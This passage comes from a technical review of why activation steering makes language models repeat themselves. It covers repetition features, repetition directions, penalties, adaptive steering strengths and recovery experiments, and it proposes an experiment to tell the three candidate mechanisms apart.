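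The highest figure may not represent loops, however. Answers from that set were more diverse than normal, with a ratio of 1.17, whereas long runs of one word would have lowered the ratio. Answers of three or four words would explain both numbers, since they rarely repeat a word and the detector flags anything under 20 characters. Such answers would be closer to truncation collapse than to repetition. The same explanation could apply to the last row of the table. Another of the five sets is a more convincing case of looping, with 27.8% of its answers flagged and a diversity of 0.30.

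### Features selected for causing repetition

*Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective* searched for SAE features that cause repetition. The researchers first looked for the layers that contribute most to repeating a token, by measuring how strongly each layer favoured "Jack" over "Jackson" after a prompt such as "He hit Jack Jack Jack". The middle and final layers contributed most.

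The researchers then tested every feature in two such layers of GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They raised each feature to about twice its usual activation and scored the model's answers to questions for repetition. The score is essentially the share of words that occur more than once in the text. They called a feature a "repetition feature" if it scored 0.4 or more, a threshold they chose after judging by hand which of a sample of texts were repetitive.

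The table gives average scores on questions that ask for long lists, such as lists of famous songs. These questions provoke repetition even without steering. The last three columns show the effect of changing all the selected features in a layer at once, or an equal number of random ones.

| Model and layer | Unsteered | Random features raised | Repetition features raised | Repetition features switched off |
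|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, layer 9 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 22 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 24 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.19 |

The contrast between the two middle columns is partly circular. The researchers selected repetition features because amplifying them produced high scores, then amplified them again and measured the same score on questions from the same datasets. They drew the random features from those that had scored below 0.4, so the control group excluded every feature already known to cause repetition. The comparison shows that the effect is reproducible, but not that these features represent repetition inside the model or cause more of it than other vectors of equal length would.

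The search itself is more informative, because only 10 to 13 of the roughly 16,000 features in a layer of Gemma's SAE passed the threshold for any one set of questions. Nearly all features failed to make the text repetitive at twice their usual activation, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that any push causes loops. But the researchers didn't match the lengths of the pushes, so some features may have failed because their pushes were smaller.

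Many of the features that reached the threshold may have done so by chance. In layer 22 of Gemma, 25 features reached it on at least one of the three sets of questions, but 21 of them did so on only one. The other four reached it on more than one set, and chance alone would produce far fewer such features among 16,000.

Features that recurred across question sets mostly concerned names, time and mathematics. One can't tell whether these features are especially prone to cause repetition without knowing what share of all features concern the same subjects. They might be, since names and numbers recur often in ordinary text. Even if they are, a label such as "date ranges and time periods" doesn't describe a general repetition mechanism.

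Two of the published examples suggest that the selected features cause loops in different ways. A Gemma feature for periods of time made the model answer a physics question with "period period period", as one would expect if the vector promotes a word directly. A feature for names of places and people made a model repeat the whole question, "Can an object have a negative distance traveled?", although the question has nothing to do with names. The model was evidently copying the context. Both features count as repetition features because the score doesn't distinguish between these kinds of loop. It doesn't distinguish loops from phrase recycling either. With every word weighted equally, the earlier single-word loop about a bridge scores 0.75, and the phrase-recycling example scores 0.89.

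Switching the features off is a less circular test, because the researchers hadn't selected them for that effect. It reduced repetition on list questions, most clearly in GPT-2, where the score fell from 0.37 to 0.19. It had almost no effect on simple factual questions, which already caused little repetition. Some of these features may therefore also contribute to ordinary repetition. But the researchers tested random features as a control only when amplifying, so the drop could partly come from changing many features at once. Features for names and dates are also likely to be active in lists of songs and films, and suppressing them changes what the model lists.

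### A direction for repetition itself

A feature selected for its effect when amplified is not necessarily active in ordinary loops. In *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead started by collecting texts that loop. They used Hiraoka and Inui's criterion of three evenly spaced copies of a ten-token sequence, and also required at least 50 tokens of normal writing before the loop. They then used a classifier to select the feed-forward neurons whose activity best separated repetitive from non-repetitive text.

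They repeated this in 23 models from the Gemma, Qwen, Mistral and Llama families, the largest with 70 billion parameters. The classifiers used only 20 to 61 neurons per model and were right about 97% to 99% of the time on new examples. The activity of these neurons also varied mostly along a few directions, with one accounting for 53% of the variation on average and three for 80%.

To test whether these directions affect the output, Wang and colleagues amplified the part of the neurons' activity that lay along them. With $U$ for a matrix whose columns are the directions, the intervention is

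$$h' = h + \alpha\,UU^{\top}h$$

Here $h$ is the activity of the selected neurons, not the whole residual stream. Unlike adding a fixed steering vector, this intervention strengthens a signal that the text has already produced, so it changes nothing if the signal is absent. Amplification increased repetition in every model.

Wang and colleagues measured how fast the log-odds of repetition rose with $\alpha$, starting from no intervention. The average increase was 0.19 per unit of $\alpha$, which multiplies the odds by about 1.2. The increase ranged from 0.08 in Qwen3.5-27B to 0.60 in the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B among the Qwen models, and from 0.08 to 0.29 among the Gemma models.

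Stronger steering didn't always cause more repetition, and several curves levelled off or fell slightly at high strengths. Wang and colleagues attribute this to steering directions that are accurate only near the model's normal states. The rule for counting loops may also have contributed. If they applied the same rule to steered text as to their original examples, it would have excluded loops that started within the first 50 tokens, and strong steering makes early loops more likely.

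Wang and colleagues also traced how the neurons' activity changes as a text begins to loop. They mapped the regions of activity typical of repetitive text and of normal text. In their representative example, the activity starts in the normal region during the prompt and the first sentences, moves towards the repetitive region as the phrase that will repeat begins, and stays there once the loop is established.

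The path is almost bound to end in the repetitive region, because that region is defined using texts that are already looping. The path's approach to the region is more interesting, because it suggests that the change begins before the text contains several copies of the repeated passage. We can't tell from one example how often this happens.

The same map could help compare steered and ordinary loops. Suppose a vector for bridges makes a model write "bridge bridge bridge". If the vector triggers the ordinary mechanism, the neurons' activity should enter the repetitive region before or just as the loop begins. If the vector merely forces the same word at every step, the activity might enter that region only after several copies, in response to the repeated text, or never. Wang and colleagues steered with directions derived from repetition, so their results can't distinguish these possibilities.

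### Steering away from repetition

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Dominant Self-Conditioning Direction Drives Repetition in Unconditional Continuous Diffusion Language Models*, found that steering against repetition did not reduce it at every strength. The direction of the vector was therefore not all that mattered in the models they studied, though continuous diffusion models are a different kind of language model from those this report covers.

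A continuous diffusion language model generates all positions of a text together, rather than from left to right. It starts with random noise at every position and gradually turns the noise into word representations, typically in 64 steps in this study. It chooses the words only at the end. With self-conditioning, each step also receives the previous step's estimate of the finished text. This feedback improves quality but causes repetition. In the model ELF-B, 7.22% of four-word sequences had appeared earlier in the same text. Without the feedback, the figure fell to 0.09%, but the grammar score dropped from 79.8 to 52.0.

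Zhang and colleagues generated 4,096 texts to find a direction for repetition. They averaged the feedback in the most repetitive quarter and subtracted the average for the least repetitive quarter, much as CAA builds a steering vector from contrasting examples. They then subtracted a multiple of this direction from the feedback at every step.

| Strength | Repeated four-word sequences | Grammar | Similarity between texts | Similarity to human texts |
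|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.22% | 79.8 | 29.2 | 22.2 |
| 0.5 | 4.52% | 80.8 | 29.8 | 19.1 |
| 1 | 3.11% | 81.2 | 31.3 | 11.7 |
| 2 | 1.85% | 82.7 | 35.9 | 4.9 |
| 4 | 1.58% | 83.3 | 44.2 | 1.0 |

The steering direction clearly mattered at moderate strength. At a strength of 0.5, a random direction of the same length gave 8.62% repetition, and a direction built from shuffled repetition scores gave 7.82%, both slightly more repetition than with no steering.

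At still higher strengths, repetition in ELF-B rose again and the quality of individual texts declined. A second diffusion model, LangFlow, showed the same pattern, with repetition falling up to strength 2 and rising at 4. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is over-steering. The vector still pointed away from repetition, so strong steering can increase repetition even when its direction should reduce it.

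The fourth column of the table shows that different texts from ELF-B became more alike well before repetition returned, which hints at what goes wrong. Each text starts from different noise, so we would expect this if the constant push were gradually outweighing everything specific to each text, much as a strong steering vector outweighs the prompt in an ordinary language model.

ELF-B differs too much from ordinary language models for the analogy to settle how steered loops work. Its repetition builds up through feedback between denoising steps, not through words already written. Zhang and colleagues also steered that feedback rather than a residual stream, and they measured scattered repeats rather than endless loops. Their result can't show whether copying heads sustain a steered loop, but it gives a reason to test ordinary models with strong vectors that point away from repetition. If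 those models looped, the loops would be hard to attribute to the vector's meaning.

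## What remedies and removals reveal about the cause of steered loops

The remedies that stop a loop are clues to what keeps it going. Researchers have tried to reduce repetition in steered models by penalising repeated words, limiting the strength of the steering and steering fewer tokens. The table shows what each of the three candidate answers predicts for these and other tests, with the results so far.

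| Test | Steering triggers an ordinary loop | The vector sustains the loop by itself | The vector starts the loop, copying sustains it | Results so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle length | As in the unsteered model, often a whole sentence | One token under greedy decoding | One token or a phrase, with words the vector promotes | Single words and phrases both occur |
| Entropy from one copy to the next | Falls | Stays the same | Falls | No measurements |
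| Sampling instead of greedy decoding | Far fewer loops | A mixture of promoted words, unless one dominates | Fewer loops, but the promoted words return | No consistent effect on degenerate output |
| Repetition penalty | Fewer loops, with normal text instead | Promoted words take turns, then the loop can return | Fewer loops, but the promoted words return | Less repetition, but always alongside other changes |
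| Removing the vector mid-loop | Loop continues | Loop ends, unless the copies alone can continue it | Loop continues if there are enough copies | Tests on off-topic text, not on loops |
| Disabling induction heads | Loops become rarer | No effect | Loops still start but end sooner | No experiments |

The first row suggests that steered loops don't all have the same cause. A vector that promotes one token can explain a run of "E", but not the repetition of a whole question about negative distances.

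In *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) steered a Llama and a Qwen model towards a chosen verb tense, such as the past, or aspect, such as the progressive ("is driving"). Replacing greedy decoding with top-p sampling at a temperature of 0.7 had no consistent effect on the share of degenerate outputs. Sampling prevents most loops in unsteered models, so this result seems to count against the idea that steering merely triggers loops. But their measure also classed any sentence without a verb as degenerate, so sampling could have prevented some loops while producing more verbless sentences.

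### Repetition penalties

The usual repetition penalty, set to 1.1, divides the positive logits of tokens already in the text by 1.1, so a logit of 20 becomes 18.2. Like a presence penalty, it doesn't grow each time a token repeats, so an established loop can continue despite it.

A repetition penalty may also fail to stop a loop that the vector sustains by itself. Suppose a joy vector fixes the logits of "happiness", "laughter" and "ecstatic" at 20, 19 and 18.5 before the penalty, and no other token exceeds 17. Greedy decoding writes "happiness", then "laughter", then "ecstatic". Once all three words are penalized, "happiness" has the highest logit again, at 18.2, and repeats for the rest of the output.

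McKenzie and colleagues used a repetition penalty of 1.1 in their study of recovery from steering and did not test the models without it. Their outputs still degenerated into repetition at high steering strengths, so this penalty is evidently not enough to prevent it.

*A Coin Flip Per Token* compares steering with and without three safeguards, but it switches them on and off together. One safeguard rescales the steered stream to its original length, another caps its component along the steering vector, and the third is a repetition penalty of 1.1. In Gemma-2-2B steered against toxicity, the three together lowered perplexity from about 82 to 30 and cut the repetition of three- and four-word sequences to about a third. The paper credits the safeguards with keeping the activations close to their natural range. But the repetition penalty acts on the logits, and it could account for much of the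 drop in repetition.

The paper claims that steering causes repetition by suppressing likely continuations, and cites Louapre's *The Eiffel Tower Llama* (2025), but that article doesn't make this claim. Its nearest evidence is that steered answers became less probable under the unsteered model, and more repetitive, as steering strength increased. This would happen if steering suppressed likely words, but also if it only made other words more likely.

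Suppression can explain the loops only if steering weakens new continuations more than copied ones. If it lowered the logits of both equally, repeated text would gain no advantage. Neither study measured this difference. One could test for it by comparing the logits of the looping token and its highest-scoring alternatives, with and without the vector, at the step where a loop begins.

Louapre also tried a penalty of 1.1 while lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5. Repetition fell, fluency improved, and the answers still referred to the tower. A lower temperature normally makes loops more likely, so the penalty probably caused the drop in repetition. If the vector had been forcing the same few words at every step, penalising those words might also have reduced references to the tower. The result is evidence against a loop sustained by the vector alone at that strength, but it is weak because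 a single mention of the tower can be enough for a good score.

### Limiting the push

Another approach is to adjust the steering strength to the state of the model. Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, choose a separate strength for each token and layer. They first record activations on prompts for which the model shows the target behaviour. With $d$ for the distance from the centre of these activations, and $d_{0.95}$ for the distance within which 95% of them lie, the strength is

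$$\alpha = \max\{\alpha : d(h + \alpha v) \leq d_{0.95}\}$$

If no steering strength brings the state within this distance, the method uses the strength that brings it closest. The distance gives more weight to deviations in directions where the recorded activations vary little.

Vogels and colleagues compared their method with CAA and with MERA, which sets the steering strength based on the error that a linear classifier predicts. The table shows their results for steering open-ended answers towards or away from refusal. A positive success score is the share of unsuitable answers that steering corrected, and a negative score is the share of suitable answers that it made unsuitable.

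| Method | Gemma-2-2B, perplexity | Gemma-2-2B, success | Llama-3.1-8B, perplexity | Llama-3.1-8B, success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-Distribution Steering | 7.85 | 0.92 | 5.39 | 0.86 |
| MERA | 18.10 | 0.01 | 27.53 | −1.00 |
| CAA at strength 1 | 6.86 | 0.93 | 5.00 | 0.75 |

In-Distribution Steering, which keeps activations within their normal range, avoided the collapse seen with MERA, but so did CAA at a fixed, modest strength. In-Distribution Steering also worked well on other behaviours, where CAA often had little effect.

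Vogels and colleagues attribute the collapse to MERA's larger steering strengths. In Gemma, MERA's average strength for refusal was 0.28, compared with 0.12 for their own method. But MERA also averaged 0.28 when steering a preference for immediate rewards, and perplexity there was only 3.92, so average strength alone doesn't explain the collapse. The vectors' directions may matter, or their lengths, which can differ between behaviours.

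When a user asked about obtaining amphetamines, the steered model began its answer with "Here are some common" and then broke down into fragments such as "amphe", "for the" and "Here". "Amphe" is the beginning of a word in the prompt, and "Here" is the first word of the answer. The model apparently still took some of the repeated material from its context, as one would expect if copying contributed to the collapse. This is only one example, though, and Vogels and colleagues did not measure repetition.

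Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, did measure it. They steered Llama-3.3-70B towards honesty or compassion after a system prompt had told it to be deceptive or dismissive. Two of their methods leave a token alone if it already fits the target. Let $\hat v$ be the steering direction with length 1, $\rho$ the component of the stream along it, and $m$ the boundary that a classifier draws between the two behaviours. When $\rho < m$, one method moves the state to a fixed target $s$, and the other reflects it across the boundary, with $\alpha$ scaling the size of the step:

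$$h' = h + (s-\rho)\hat v \qquad \text{or} \qquad h' = h + 2\alpha(m-\rho)\hat v$$

With the second method, a token just below the boundary receives almost no push. Ordinary steering pushes every token equally.

When steering towards honesty, all three methods had similar coherence scores in single answers, about 87 to 89 out of 100, but they differed over longer conversations. Across 20 five-turn conversations about honesty and 40 ten-turn conversations about compassion, ordinary steering produced the most repetition of sentences and four-word sequences from earlier turns. The reflecting method produced the least, about as much as an unsteered honest model in the honesty conversations. Coherence also declined over the compassion conversations under ordinary steering, but not under the other two methods.

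The selective methods avoided repetition while still steering the model. On MASK, a test of honesty under pressure to lie, one raised the model's score from 53.6% to 81.2% and the other to 75.5%. Unnecessary pushes therefore seem to contribute to repetition. This doesn't identify a mechanism, because a smaller total push would directly promote words less, damage good continuations less and leave less repeated text to copy. Reused sentences in later turns are also closer to phrase recycling than to loops.

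### Steering fewer tokens

Steering only some tokens offers a better clue, since a vector can't directly force a word at a step where it isn't applied. The method in *A Coin Flip Per Token* decides at random whether to steer each token. In Gemma-2-2B, repetition and perplexity both rose with the share of steered tokens. Steering about half of them reduced toxicity by 0.237, compared with 0.263 when the method steered almost nine in ten. Steering fewer tokens can therefore reduce repetition while keeping most of the intended effect on toxicity, but the effect on fear dropped by more than half.

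When each token is steered with probability one half, the chance that ten particular tokens in a row are all steered is about one in a thousand. If the vector had to force every copy of a word, the unsteered tokens should quickly end a run. If copying sustained the run, it could continue through them. The published averages don't distinguish these cases, but researchers could use the same set-up to compare the probability of the repeated word at steered and unsteered steps within one loop. This comparison would not completely remove the vector's influence, because unsteered tokens still attend to steered ones in the cache.

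*VERS* (2026), a study of steering in reasoning models, uses much wider gaps. It adds a vector only at paragraph breaks, which are about 3% to 5% of tokens and occur about 36 times per answer. Repetition fell over the course of the steered answers, but stayed flat when a random vector of the same length was added at the same places. If any disturbance could trigger an ordinary loop, one might expect dozens of brief disturbances per answer to cause widespread looping. They evidently did not at the strength used, though stronger ones might.

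The timing of steering matters as well as its frequency. In one example that Klerings and colleagues examined by hand, the unsteered model wrote "It is snowing." Steering towards the past tense just before the verb produced "It was snowing.", while steering the final tokens during generation produced "It was a day". From a small set of such examples, they conclude that late or prolonged steering can cause degeneration. This agrees with the finding that steering only early tokens reduces collapse in CAA, although the degeneration in this example is a changed topic or an incomplete sentence rather than a loop.

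One of their tasks tested whether steering could override copying. The prompt gave two examples of a sentence being repeated, then a third sentence for the model to repeat. When steered towards the past, Llama changed "He has thought about this." to "He had not thought about anything else." The vector overrode the copying pattern, though part of the original sentence remained. In this task and a similar one that changed the tense or aspect of a sentence, steering succeeded without degeneration in 18% to 73% of cases, compared with 94% to 96% for tense in freely chosen sentences. At useful strengths, then, both the context and the vector influence the next word.

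### Recovery and removal

McKenzie and colleagues came closest to removing the vector partway through an answer. They asked Llama-3.3-70B practical questions, such as how to organise a closet, while steering it with unrelated SAE features. They then gave the model the first 500 to 2,000 characters of off-topic answers as the start of its own answer and let it continue without steering. Only the text carried over, so the cache held no entries computed under steering.

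The unsteered model explicitly restarted its answer in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of these restarts improved the answer. With steering left on, the model restarted in only 2% to 3% of cases and improved its answer in about half of them. Off-topic text alone can therefore prompt a correction, and continued steering makes corrections rarer and less successful. Most answers contained no explicit restart even without steering, although some may have returned to the topic without one.

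Looping text would probably be harder to leave than off-topic text, since every copy makes another more likely. But the experiment suggests that steering could prolong a loop by suppressing the restarts that would otherwise end it, even without promoting the repeated words.

While steering continues, the model's next words still depend on earlier ones. McKenzie and colleagues scored steered continuations for relevance from 0 to 100. The average rose from 8.7 with no on-topic text before the continuation to 30.4 after on-topic text from an unsteered answer. Text that followed the model's own corrections averaged 54.5, but this probably exaggerates the benefit of self-correction, because the researchers included only cases where the correction had improved the answer.

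Telling the model to stop and get back on track if it went off-topic also raised the rate of successful recovery, from 3.8% to 14.8%. Recovery was most common slightly below the steering strength at which first attempts scored 30 out of 100, and it became rarer as stronger steering led to repetition. This decline would be expected if strong steering weakens the context's influence, but the loops themselves could also prevent recovery.

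Some SAE features also contribute to recovery. Switching off 26 features that respond differently to on-topic and off-topic answers lowered the recovery rate from 3.8% to 2.8%, while switching off comparable random features gave a rate of 4.2%. If strong steering disrupts these 26 features, loops might last longer. Amplifying the features during a loop would test this.

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) reports a different kind of removal, in which a vector was added at one layer and subtracted at a later one, keeping everything the layers in between had computed. In all 14 cases, across a Qwen and a Llama model, the effect on simple word tasks disappeared unless the subtraction came late in the network, at about layer 18 at the earliest. Within a single step, the effect therefore seems to depend on the vector itself through most of the network. If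 the same is true of loops, a loop that continues after steering stops must depend on the text or on cache entries computed during steering.

### An experiment to separate the three answers

There appears to be no published experiment that removes a steering vector after a loop has begun, or that disables induction heads in a looping steered model. If a loop continued after the vector was removed, the vector could still have been sustaining it alone until then, because the copies already in the text may be enough for an unsteered model to continue the loop. Keeping the vector in place and preventing the model from copying would be a more decisive test.

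Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B would be suitable models because their failures under steering are well documented. The 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model would also be suitable because Mahaut and Franzon have already traced the heads that support repetition in it. For each model, researchers would collect 200 loops from concept vectors, 200 from random vectors of the same lengths and 200 without steering. They would steer with vectors about half, one and four times the typical length of the model's residual stream activations, since the mechanism may change with strength. If random vectors produced too few loops at these lengths, that would count against the idea that any strong push triggers loops.

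The researchers would pause each loop after 2, 5 and 20 copies and compute the probability that the phrase starts again, using the model's full distribution before any truncation or penalty. They would do this under five conditions:

1. Steering continues and the text stays unchanged.
2. Steering continues, but unrelated text of equal length replaces all copies except the latest.
3. Steering continues with all the copies in place, but without the 1% to 3% of heads that have the highest induction scores.
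4. Steering stops, but the steered cache remains.
5. Steering stops, and the model recomputes the cache from the text.

In the second condition, the text has no earlier instance of the end of the phrase being followed by its beginning, so an induction head has nothing to copy. The third condition needs a control that disables the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers. Only a small share of heads should be disabled, because Doan and colleagues found that removing more brought repetition back. The fourth and fifth conditions together show how much of the vector's influence remains in the cache.

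| Condition | Steering triggers an ordinary loop | The vector sustains the loop by itself | The vector starts the loop, copying sustains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering on, all copies | High | High | High |
| Steering on, one copy | Low | High | Moderate |
| Steering on, induction heads disabled | Much lower | Still high | Lower, but not negligible |
| Steering off, cache recomputed | High | High or low | High after enough copies |

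"Moderate" here means high enough to start a loop occasionally but too low to keep one going for long. If the probability is high only when steering and copies are both present, that would instead suggest that neither is sufficient alone. The unsteered loops are the reference for the third row. If disabling the heads lowers the probability of another copy from 0.95 to 0.40 in unsteered loops but only to 0.93 in steered ones, copying does little to sustain the steered loops.

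The same data would supply the missing entropy measurements. Letting the model generate freely after each intervention would also show whether normal text, another promoted word or a new loop replaces the original loop.

Disabling induction heads may not remove all copying, since larger models seem to have other ways to reuse earlier text. If the probability stayed high in the third condition but dropped in the second, some other part of the network would probably be doing the copying.
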